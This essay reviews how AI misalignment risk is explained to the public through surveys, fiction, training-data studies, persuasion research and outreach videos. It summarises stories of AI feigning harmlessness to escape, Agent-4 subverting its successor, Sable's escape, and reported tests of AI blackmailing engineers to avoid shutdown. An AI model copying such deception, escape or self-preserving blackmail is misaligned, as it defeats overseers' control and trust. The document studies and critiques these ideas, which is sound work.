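This modest correlation doesn't show that explanation persuades. Worry may lead people to the literature, and someone who expects very powerful AI soon has a reason both to read about it and to worry. In addition, about 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They know the terms because of their jobs, and they agreed far less than academics that the risks are overstated (an average of 1.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.3). A small group like this could produce much of a correlation this weak,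 even if learning the terms had no effect on anyone else.

### Which explanations do people like?

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductory pieces to about 28 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each piece and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* ranked first, and a talk by Gates about what AI researchers think ranked second. Essays by Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell and a talk by Paul Christiano were next. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern methods ranked seventh, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI ranked last.

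Gates and Burns concluded that these researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field, wanted empirical evidence, and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. But the pieces also make different claims. Commenters under the post pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI is dangerous. The researchers may have preferred Steinhardt because he gave them less to disagree with. They could also see who had written each piece, so his standing in the field may have helped. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, and the gap between the top two on liking (5.7 against 5.4 out of 7) was small enough to be due to chance.

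Above all, Gates and Burns didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Field's results suggest this omission matters. His respondents found an excerpt from the same Russell essay the most convincing of the four readings he randomly assigned, but it had no clear effect on their beliefs.

Some commenters thought Steinhardt's approach might work slowly, by getting researchers to think about nearby topics until they were ready for the main argument. This alarmed another commenter, who said people should choose arguments because they are true, not because they are convincing. The reply was that nobody had proposed saying anything false, and that starting with points the other person accepts is a fair way to argue for either side.

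AI Impacts measured whether arguments changed people's minds, with confusing results. In the main round, 500 people each read one of eleven arguments without counterarguments. Risk estimates rose for 20% of them, fell for 15% and stayed the same for 65%. Some of this was noise, since people who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because they couldn't find their old number. One of the eleven was a dummy, introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but saying only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third worst at raising estimates but third best at seeming compelling.

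The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because events move too fast or people acquire catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI systems with goals of their own, the subject of the four steps, raised them less. With about 45 people per argument, the order could easily change in another poll. AI Impacts also asked people whether they understood the argument, but its write-up doesn't include the results. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and cut his estimate from 26% to 0%.

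### Does understanding change concern?

More recent studies have looked at knowledge and concern together, though mostly for AI in general. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) compared students' answers before and after one-day school workshops. Afterwards, students rated their knowledge of AI considerably higher (r = 0.445, a medium effect) and said they better understood how AI is trained. Their attitudes hardly changed. The only detectable difference, in worry about jobs, was small (r = 0.106) and only just statistically significant, so it could be chance given that several questions were tested. The students were also judging their own knowledge, and people can leave an enjoyable workshop overestimating how much they understand.

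*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) compared 139 university students by subject. Computing and data science students scored higher than the others when asked about AI risks explicitly, but the groups didn't differ significantly when they rated the risks in concrete scenarios, such as misinformation, biased decisions and autonomous weapons. Technical students may be better than others at recognising a risk by name without finding it more serious in a scenario. The sample is small, and none of these scenarios involved an AI system that hides its goals, so a lesson on the four steps could have a different effect.

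## Can fiction teach the problem without misleading people?

A story can show students why an AI system might hide its goals by putting them in the position of someone with something to hide, so that hiding seems sensible. But the writer also decides what happens next, and can make a false idea as vivid as a true one. People who worry about AI have tried several kinds of fiction, which suit different parts of the explanation.

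### Three genies and a sausage

In 2023 a fiction writer on the forum LessWrong asked for "AI fables", short stories with a lesson that people could read aloud around a fire. The writer disliked propaganda and wanted the fables to teach smaller ideas, such as instrumental convergence, and let readers decide for themselves how worried to be. Old stories about djinn and golems already teach one such idea, that a servant who does exactly what you say may not do what you want.

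A commenter contributed a scene from *Soul Bound*, an online serial novel, in which a singer called Kafana tries out three genies. When she wishes for a tasty sausage, Tom, the weakest, gives her one on a plate. Dick is stronger, and when she makes the same wish, the sausage appears through her head. She words the wish more carefully, and falling sausages crush cities. She succeeds only when she tells Dick to read her mind and do what would please her most if she understood all the consequences. Harry, the strongest, sincerely wants to help, but he grants only one wish and nobody can stop him once he starts. Kafana asks for as much human happiness as possible and sees crowded cages of people on drug drips. Then her friend wishes for Tom to become as powerful as Harry, and Tom grows.

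Kafana asks Tom and Dick for the same thing, so the reader can see that a stronger genie made the wish dangerous. The scene is less useful for explaining modern AI, because all three genies take her wish as their goal. Another commenter, who had written such stories himself, had come to think they misled people, because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence want a particular thing. Someone replied that developers may still learn how, and will then need to get the wish right. Genies illustrate the coffee robot's bad instruction, but not the coin-collecting agent's faulty training. The fables proposal also included a request for a story about faulty training.

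### The people inside the computer

Yudkowsky published "That Alien Message" in 2008, and in 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated version, adapted by Arthur Frost. It takes place on a planet like ours where one person in a thousand is as clever as Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every 1.005 seconds. People work out that the flickers encode a picture, which takes about seven weeks to arrive and contains about four million bits. The next picture comes ten years later. After four pictures, scientists have worked out most of the physics of a five-dimensional universe. After a thousand years, they understand that the pictures are frames of a video in which tentacled creatures who are not very intelligent are trying to teach them the word "rock".

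The people are living in a simulation on the creatures' computer, and the creatures could switch it off. So the people play dumb, saying "rock" when they see a rock. This pleases the creatures, who soon connect them to the internet. The people search it for security holes, study alien biology, and send a few emails that seem to come from one creature to another. The emails get a laboratory to make proteins that assemble into tiny machines. By then the people have been working for a million years, but only about three hours have passed for the creatures. It is over three days later, and the creatures never suspect anything.

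The viewer sides with the AI throughout. The people in the simulation, who stand for the AI, don't hate anyone and have an excellent reason to lie. A viewer who has approved of the lie may be slow to notice that the tentacled creatures being deceived stand for humans. This introduces deception better than a warning that machines may deceive us, because the viewer has already worked out why they would. The story also gives a sense of scale, since the people live through a million years in three hours of their keepers' time and so think about three billion times faster.

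### A villain for next season

*Writing Doom* (2024), a short film by Suzy Shepherd, presents the argument about AI risk through a discussion among television writers. They have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season, and a machine-learning PhD has just joined the team. The other writers keep trying to get back to what the heroes are doing, so he has to keep explaining why the heroes are in trouble.

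Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute, which gave the film the top prize in a contest, that she wanted each writer in the film to have a way into the subject. One loves music and has already wondered why people care about it when it doesn't obviously help them survive. This makes it easier for him to grasp that an AI might also end up valuing something arbitrary. The film uses the familiar comparison with chess to explain why nobody can say exactly how an AI would win.

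Shepherd's account also shows how easily a careful film can leave out the main point. An AI safety researcher checked her first draft closely and approved it. About a week before filming, a second adviser told her that she had missed the main reason to worry, which is that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to misbehave. She then added a speech about a small child who inherits a billion-dollar company. The second adviser also questioned a line copied from the institute's own web page and a character's remark that ChatGPT wants to be helpful. She kept the line, and she thought the remark was acceptable from a non-expert character, since a more accurate script was starting to sound like a philosophy paper.

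She was more troubled by her power over the argument. She told the institute that she could have made an equally good film in which AI risk didn't matter, and that fiction with a message feels to her like propaganda. On an adviser's instructions, she had her expert admit that the arguments are fuzzy. But nobody at the table is both an expert and a sceptic, so viewers see the expert doubt himself but don't hear a well-informed opponent's reply.

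In her later film *Seat at the Table*, a girl called Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its flagship system, Liam, whom she imagines as a polite and precocious child. The company's co-founder says that Liam 7 is too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control it. Viewers won't confuse Liam with the Terminator, but they may assume he has a child's motives, a mistake they were likely to make anyway. The film partly guards against this by presenting the child as Eva's idea of the system, not its real form.

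### Stories that end in extinction

*AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is closer to a forecast. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company uses AI to speed up AI research, so that each system helps to build the next. One of them, Agent-4, doesn't share the company's goals. Its job is to design Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. With a Chinese competitor close behind, the company finds evidence of this plan and has to decide whether to carry on. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company carries on and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

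Unlike a fable, this format can show how a series of ordinary decisions under competition might add up to a disaster. Dates also let readers check the forecast as time passes. But the authors chose roughly the year they considered most likely, and their median estimates were later. Readers who remember only the title may conclude in January 2028 that the danger has passed.

Yudkowsky and Soares use both short parables and a long story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In one parable, intelligent birds feel that a nest is right only if it contains a prime number of stones, and two of them argue about whether creatures from another world would feel the same. Human readers can see that they wouldn't, and can then ask which of their own values a machine would find equally odd. The middle of the book follows Sable, an AI that its developers leave running on famous mathematical problems.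 It escapes, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually spreads a disease. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that real events would go differently. They claim to know how the story ends but not how it gets there, just as someone can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without predicting the moves.

### Remembering things that didn't happen

Yudkowsky had already set out the main objection to this kind of writing in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that whenever he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They would ask about the nuclear war in *The Terminator* as if it were a historical event. Viewers don't believe that the film is true, but they remember the war as something that once happened and might happen again. A writer chose the event because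 it suited the plot, so it isn't evidence of what real machines will do.

Yudkowsky admits to doing this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised he was defending a fictional character as if he were real.

He also argued that a story can't express uncertainty. He imagined a hero creeping through an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%. A forecaster could write this, but a novelist has to pick one weapon. Someone who then asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the hard part of working out why that possibility deserved attention over all the others.

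A story from the US Air Force shows how quickly people can confuse fiction with fact. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, its chief of AI test and operations, described training a drone in simulation to destroy missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site, but its operator sometimes told it not to fire, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to control it. Hamilton later explained that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run it. The tower is an excellent illustration of why forbidding one bad action at a time doesn't work, but the story isn't evidence about drones, and people who heard only the first version had no way to tell that it was fictional.

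Hamilton added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but then the claim rests on reasoning, and the story of the dead operator adds no support to it.

### The price of detail

Suppose a story about an AI takeover has five steps. A company automates its research, its system acquires the wrong goal, tests fail to reveal this, competition keeps the company from stopping, and the system defeats the people who later try to stop it. A reader might give each step an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so the whole story probably won't happen. Adding five more details at 80% each, such as the month and the weapon, lowers the chance to about 11%.

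Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, but readers don't feel it becoming less likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within a year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. People gave the earthquake scenario higher estimates, although any flood it caused would also count as a flood in North America. The earthquake explained the flood, and that made the flood seem more likely. Writers add details to make one event seem to follow from another in the same way.

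The arithmetic is easy to misuse, though. Steps in a story are rarely independent. For example, a system with the wrong goal may hide it, which makes tests more likely to miss it. An ending can also be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If an AI has ten independent ways to escape and each has a 10% chance of working, any particular escape story will probably be false, but the chance that at least one of them works is about 65%. A reader can therefore reject every detail of Sable's escape and still expect Sable to escape. But the story gives readers no reason to think that there are ten ways out, or that each has a 10% chance, even if they accept every detail.

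### What a story can show

People usually defend fiction by saying that it can show an outcome is coherent without claiming that it is probable. If someone says that a computer program couldn't possibly hurt anyone because it has no hands, a single consistent story can refute them. "That Alien Message" does this well, using emails to get laboratory staff to do the physical work. But readers check a plot much less strictly than an engineer checks a design, so a story can seem coherent to them when it isn't. Millions of people have watched *The Terminator*, which depends on time travel, without finding it incoherent.

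Other defenders say that people will imagine the risk through stories whether or not anyone writes good ones, so the choice is between better stories and *The Terminator*. One supporter of scenario-writing thought that films and novels had done more than academic papers to make people take nuclear war and asteroids seriously, and that it didn't matter if critics called the new stories science fiction. This is reasonable, but the people who watched films about nuclear war already knew about Hiroshima, so the films only had to make a known danger vivid. A film about superintelligence also has to persuade people that the danger is real, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to that part.

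Readers can also object when an author wins an argument by inventing facts in a story. Yudkowsky presented one of his later fictional dialogues as non-fiction with a fictional frame, and a reader accused him of smuggling in evidence. The reader agreed that the losing character's arguments were weak, but thought the story made the replies to them look stronger than they were.

### Is "That Alien Message" a fair comparison?

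When the animated version appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called it a really fun story and a really bad analogy for AI risk. The people in the simulation have a whole universe to compute with and can run physical experiments in it, whereas an AI has only the computers we give it. Humanity as a whole has more computing power than the AI until the AI takes over part of the world, which is the difficult step.

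The commenter also thought it ridiculous that people could deduce how five-dimensional creatures reproduce from a video of them touching a rock. Frost's script already includes a reply to this. Each bit of data can at most halve your uncertainty, and four pictures contain about sixteen million bits. But that is an upper limit on what anyone could learn, and according to the script, its scientists weren't close to it. People can also learn only about things that affect the picture, and a video of creatures touching a rock contains very little about how they reproduce. Even when the data contains the answer, there may be far too many possible explanations to search through.

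Finally, the creatures have never met a simulated civilisation before, whereas a dangerous AI will come after many weaker ones that people will have learned from. The commenter joked that the creatures' first message should have been a threat to delete the universe, because the last people they contacted had attacked their internet. Real developers have had some warning of this kind. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes tests in which AI systems from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down.

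One defender answered that people shouldn't reason from analogies anyway, but should test a model of how the world works against many stories instead of picking the one that looks most like the present. This didn't satisfy another critic, who said Yudkowsky seems to believe that AI really will go roughly like this, with a very fast takeover and no warning. A third commenter agreed that the analogy was poor but thought the story showed fairly well why very superhuman AI would be a problem if it was misaligned and nobody had taken serious precautions.

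The third commenter is about right, as changing the story's assumptions shows. If the people thought only a hundred times faster than the creatures, had modest computers, and knew that the creatures had caught other simulations cheating, they might well fail to escape. But they would still have a reason to look stupid and harmless until they could escape, because the creatures could still switch them off. The story therefore helps explain why an AI might deceive us, but it is a poor guide to whether the AI would succeed. The video doesn't draw this distinction, and its plot doesn't encourage viewers to draw it.

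### Do these stories teach AI to misbehave?

A newer objection is that these stories could affect how AI systems behave. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. A model that learns from stories how AI characters usually behave might behave the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI.

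Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of this idea. They trained several small language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They gave the models thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option, including a scenario based on Agent-4's plans for Agent-5. A model with ordinary training data chose the bad option 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, at about 1% of the data, raised this rate to 51%, but only for scenarios that the documents covered. When the researchers added such documents only near the end of training, the rate rose to 67% or more, and also rose for the other scenarios. Documents about AI behaving well had a much larger effect, cutting the rate from 45% to 9%.

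This is good evidence that text about AI matters, but it isn't evidence against any particular film. The added documents included research papers and news articles as well as science fiction, and totaled about 5.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 40,000 novels. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions rather than taking actions. Developers use further training to make a model helpful and safe. After that training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout its initial training chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did, though models that saw them only late still did worse.

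Stories had a weak effect even when researchers designed them to help. Tice and colleagues added a kindly AI to public-domain novels, for example by giving Huck a steadfast AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. These novels did much less good than plain documents about AI in dangerous situations, possibly because most of a novel is about something else.

Anthropic had more success with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's technical account of the blackmail problem, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI character to act. They think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction, but this is an inference, because nobody trained a Claude without science fiction for comparison. Training on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AI, or roughly a hundred novels, significantly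 reduced misbehaviour in their tests. Stories combined with documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but this doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it says its checks can't yet rule out catastrophic behaviour.

Two experiments from September 2026 suggest that what a model learns from stories can be specific but fragile. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on very short stories in which helpful characters became harmful after someone insulted them. The trained assistant gave sensible advice about a faulty kitchen circuit breaker until the user was rude, then recommended bypassing the breaker. The stories had no real plot, and the researchers mostly presented them as the assistant's own replies, so they were very different from a novel that appears among millions of other texts in a model's training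 data.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models and documents about motives, not fiction as such. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a code of conduct for dispatching trading ships, then on examples that fitted both the code and the pursuit of profit. When the two conflicted, the model followed the code 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour profit. If this holds for fiction, a small amount of later training could undo the influence of stories about robots, whether hostile or kindly.

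These results give developers a reason to choose their training data carefully, especially late in training. They give writers very little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI, since one more script is a tiny addition to the training data. In Tice and colleagues' study, removing almost all text about AI helped less than adding examples of AI behaving well, many of which described an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A worried writer could tell that story instead, but it would leave the audience unsure why people consider AI dangerous.

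## Do stories change minds more than arguments do?

People who worry about AI write stories to change minds, usually because they believe a story can persuade someone whom an argument wouldn't. Psychologists have tested this belief for decades, mostly with stories about health or prejudice. On average, stories do change minds. It is much less clear that they do so better than a leaflet with the same information, and any advantage is probably small.

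### Two theories of why stories work

Most people argue back when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. A smoker who reads a list of reasons to quit may think of his grandfather, who smoked until he was 90. If he watches a film about a woman with lung cancer, he may not think of his grandfather because he is wondering whether she will live to see her daughter's wedding. This immersion is called narrative transportation, and in theory it persuades people by keeping them from arguing. If so, stories should persuade better than arguments, especially among people who start out disagreeing, and the most absorbed viewers should change their minds most. It is less clear how long the change should last. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, point out that people who never thought hard about a message might forget it sooner,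 but might also keep thinking about the characters for days.

The other theory concerns psychological distance, which is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or connection to oneself. Remote events tend to feel abstract, and a story can make one concrete by showing how it would affect an ordinary working day. On this theory, the best story is about the reader's own life, and it should have the most effect on people who have never thought about the subject. It may not need a plot, since a dull paragraph about the reader's bank account could also make a risk feel close.

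The two theories lead to different choices of story about AI. "That Alien Message" is absorbing, but it takes place in another universe over a vast stretch of time. That distance shouldn't matter much if immersion persuades people, but if closeness does, a writer would do better with a plain account of an AI system that misleads the staff of the reader's local hospital.

### The average effect

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons that tested films, television, radio dramas and podcasts on 24,380 people. In 63 of these comparisons, the control group got either no message or an unrelated one. Stories moved people in the intended direction by an average of 0.236 standard deviations, so the average person who got a story was further in that direction than about 59% of the control group. Stories made purely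 to entertain were as persuasive as stories made to persuade.

The other 14 comparisons tested a story against a non-story with equivalent content, such as a factual film. Stories had an average advantage of 0.231 SD, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.133 to 0.595, so the true advantage could be large, zero or slightly negative. Factual messages very probably have some effect, even though stories had as large an average advantage over them as over no message. The two averages come from different experiments, and the one for stories against non-stories is too imprecise to subtract from the other.

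Oschatz and Marker had earlier combined 14 studies that compared a single story with a single non-story message and tested people again later. The story was more persuasive by 0.14 SD immediately and by 0.16 SD at follow-ups of up to six months. An advantage of 0.14 SD means that the average person who got the story was persuaded more than about 56% of those who got the other message. This estimate is more precise than Rahmani and colleagues', but 12 of the 14 studies were about health.

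The advantage of stories also depends on what researchers measure. Oschatz and Marker found that stories changed attitudes and intentions more, but the immediate difference for beliefs was only 0.02 SD. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more, while stories changed intentions more. Neither found a meaningful advantage for stories on beliefs, which is a problem for explaining AI risk through fiction. A health campaigner's audience already believes that cancer is real and needs persuading to get tested, but many people who hear about misalignment don't yet believe that it could happen.

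There is very little evidence on whether stories change salience, meaning how important people think an issue is. Only four of the studies that Rahmani and colleagues collected measured this, and the average effect of 0.163 SD could easily be due to chance. None of the 14 comparisons with factual messages measured salience.

It is also unclear whether stories persuade people more on film than in print. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies and found that stories had a significant effect in audio and video but not in print. Oschatz and Marker's estimates go the other way (0.23 SD for print and 0.08 for audio and video), though this difference could be due to chance.

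The averages probably overstate what a story does outside an experiment. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.322 SD in laboratories, where people have to sit and watch, but only 0.112 SD in field studies, and that smaller figure could be due to chance. Nearly all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found that the effect shrank. The average effect was similar whether researchers measured it immediately or after a delay, but that comparison was mostly between different studies.

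Experiments may understate the value of stories because participants can't choose what to watch. In several of the studies, people enjoyed the story more than the factual version. Suppose 30% of people would choose to watch a drama about AI and 10% would choose a lecture with the same content. If both were equally persuasive to their viewers, the drama would have three times the effect on the public. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that attracting an audience is the main advantage of stories, but none of their comparisons between stories and factual messages let people choose whether to watch.

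### Writing yourself into the disaster

The most direct recent test of psychological distance is *The As-If Machine* (October 2026), by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues. They built a system that asks people about their lives, writes the opening of a story in which some policy has failed, and suggests the next few words whenever people pause while continuing it. The first experiment was the one on science funding and the long wait for a specialist. In the second, people wrote about a day on which a cyberattack had disabled satellites. In both experiments, one control group read a ready-made story on the subject and the other wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

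The effects of co-writing a story about one's own life, in SD, were:

| | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

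The effect of 0.54 SD is large for six or seven minutes of writing. It means the average person who wrote about the satellite attack was more supportive of satellite security than about 71% of those who read a story about such an attack.

Making a risk feel closer to people doesn't always change what they want the government to do. Co-writing made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes much more for satellites. Similarly, subtracting one row of the results from another suggests that reading the ready-made science story, about a girl cured of cancer, made science funding feel about 0.44 SD closer than unrelated writing did. Yet its readers were no more favourable to science funding than people who had written about celebrities.

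Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. People who said they knew little about science funding moved by 0.32 SD compared with those who read the story, while the others hardly moved. If this explanation is right, AI could resemble either topic. Many people already have opinions about AI in general, but few have heard of misalignment, so a story about an AI system that hides its goals might change their views more easily.

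The results slightly favour closeness over transportation (immersion in the story) as the mechanism. Co-writers were no more immersed in their stories than the increase in closeness would predict, and closeness accounted for most of the effect on attitudes that the researchers could explain. But they measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, so people may have said that satellite security felt close because they had just decided it mattered. Oschatz and Marker also found only a small role for transportation, which accounted for about 0.01 SD of stories' immediate advantage and no detectable part of their later advantage.

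The main group and the group that read about the policy both got a story, so the experiments don't compare stories with arguments. Neither topic was AI risk, and the researchers asked about people's views only immediately afterwards.

The participants' complaints may matter more for AI than the average results. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science experiment, 13% of the complaints came from people who had focused on their own situation and lost sight of the policy. A story about extinction would be much harder to believe than one about a satellite attack. It also gives people less to write about. They can imagine a day when their bank card doesn't work, but if an AI kills everyone at once, they have no time to do anything.

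Stories may also change what people think of the speaker without changing their view of the policy. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a school district that was redrawing its boundaries. In the experiment, readers felt more respect and trust towards people whose stories described experiences than towards those whose stories mostly gave opinions, but the readers' own positions on diversity in education stayed the same. A former AI developer who tells audiences what she saw at work might similarly gain their trust without winning their support for a treaty.

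### The night everyone watched the end of the world

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, concludes that the film drew many people into the debate but had little effect on public opinion about a freeze. Support had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had already put it as high as eight in ten.

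Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found substantial changes that a poll asking only about the nuclear freeze would have missed. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet they were more likely to say they intended to take some, especially if they had watched the film.

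Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Transportation doesn't explain those changes, since people can't be immersed in a film they didn't see. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the controversy around the broadcast, which had been in the news for weeks. But other news about the Cold War could have had the same effect, and no group of Americans had missed both, so there was nobody to compare against. If the controversy was responsible, a film about AI might change more minds through the public debate it starts than through its plot, and a film that nobody debates might change very few.

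A stronger claim is that the film changed Ronald Reagan's mind. He saw it at Camp David before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in an article also titled *The Day After*, connects the film to Reagan's later change of course towards the Soviet Union and argues that it made the world safer, at least for a while. But Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes more of the entry, in which Reagan, who already believed in deterrence, concludes that America must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and to make sure there is never a nuclear war. That November the Soviet military also came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack, which could have alarmed Reagan even if he had never seen the film.

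The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn a similar connection between asteroid films and the funding of asteroid searches. *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* both came out in 1998, the year NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. But astronomers had watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter in July 1994, and a congressional committee asked NASA for a search plan that summer, so the comet could have prompted both the films and the searches. One test of the films' influence would be whether volcano monitoring got more money after 1997, when Hollywood released two films about volcanoes. At most, the asteroid example suggests that a film helps when officials already have a specific plan that they can afford.

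### Killer robots

On the site Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe an experiment they ran that is closer to AI risk. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people. Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons and about which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, so that they would be thinking about robots when asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether the words "killer robots" affected people's answers.

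Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the label did not increase opposition to the weapons or support for the campaign. She concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are frightening.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the heaviest viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the questions about films first. Young and Carpenter take this as a sign that science fiction influences its fans and hardly anyone else. But they randomized only whether people were reminded of films before giving their opinion. People chose what to watch, and those who already distrusted machines may have enjoyed films in which machines are the villains. The lack of an effect on everyone else is also hard to interpret, because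 most Americans have known about the Terminator for decades, whether or not a survey reminds them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mentioning robots has little effect on public opinion, but only weak evidence of how watching the films affected people.

### A test that would settle it

None of these experiments compares a story with an argument about AI risk. Field's study of researchers came closest, since one of his readings was an emotional account of the near future. But the study was far too small to reliably detect an advantage of 0.14 SD.

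A proper test needs five groups. Two would read a story about an AI system that behaves well until nobody can correct it. The system runs the reader's local hospital in one version and a colony on a distant planet in the other. Two more would read an argument of the same length that makes the same claims about the hospital or the colony. The fifth would read something unrelated. If transportation matters most, both stories should change more minds than either argument. If closeness matters most, the hospital versions should change more minds than the colony versions, and even the hospital argument might change more minds than the colony story.

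Each group would need about 800 people who finish the study, or 4,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.14 SD between any two groups. The researchers should also commission several stories and several arguments from different writers. With only one of each, the story might do better just because its writer was more skilled.

Everyone would then explain in their own words why the system hid its goals, estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, rate specific policies, and rank AI against problems such as housing and crime. To measure action, the researchers could give people a small bonus to keep or donate to a group working on AI safety. They should also check for false beliefs, such as that the system must have been conscious or hated its users, because a story might raise concern by misleading people.

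The same people should answer again after one month and after six months, in surveys that don't mention the first one. Before the six-month survey, a random half of each group should read a good rebuttal. People who accepted a story without arguing against it may not be ready to answer the rebuttal, in which case it would reduce the story's effect more than the argument's.

Finally, a separate sample should choose what to watch from a menu that includes filmed versions of the story and the argument alongside football highlights. This would show how many people choose the football over both, and whether more people choose the story than the argument, even if the two are equally persuasive.

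## What do videos about AI risk achieve for their cost?

Makers of AI-risk videos have become good at attracting viewers. The most successful pay less than a dollar per hour of viewing, but they don't know how watching affects viewers' beliefs.

### Who makes the videos

Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, on his own channel and as a guest on Computerphile, a channel about computer science. He mostly talks to the camera. Rational Animations, which animated "That Alien Message", employs a team and has spent about $4.4 million. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, launched the channel AI in Context in 2025. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor, and its producer comes from the film industry. Each of its first two long videos took nine to eleven weeks to make, and the script took the largest share of that time. The team also makes dozens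 of thumbnails for each video, most of them after the video is out, according to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*.

In 2026 the field also began to train new creators. The Frame Fellowship chose 11 from more than 150 applicants and brought them to San Francisco from January to March. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026), written by the fellowship's co-founder, reports that they published over 260 pieces in eight weeks and reached an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. The organisers' first lesson was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", for example by making more videos, on the grounds that outcomes follow inputs. That is a sensible rule for beginners who need practice, but a funder would want to know whether more videos do lead to better outcomes, and the rule assumes they do. *Meet the Fellows* announced a second group of 14.

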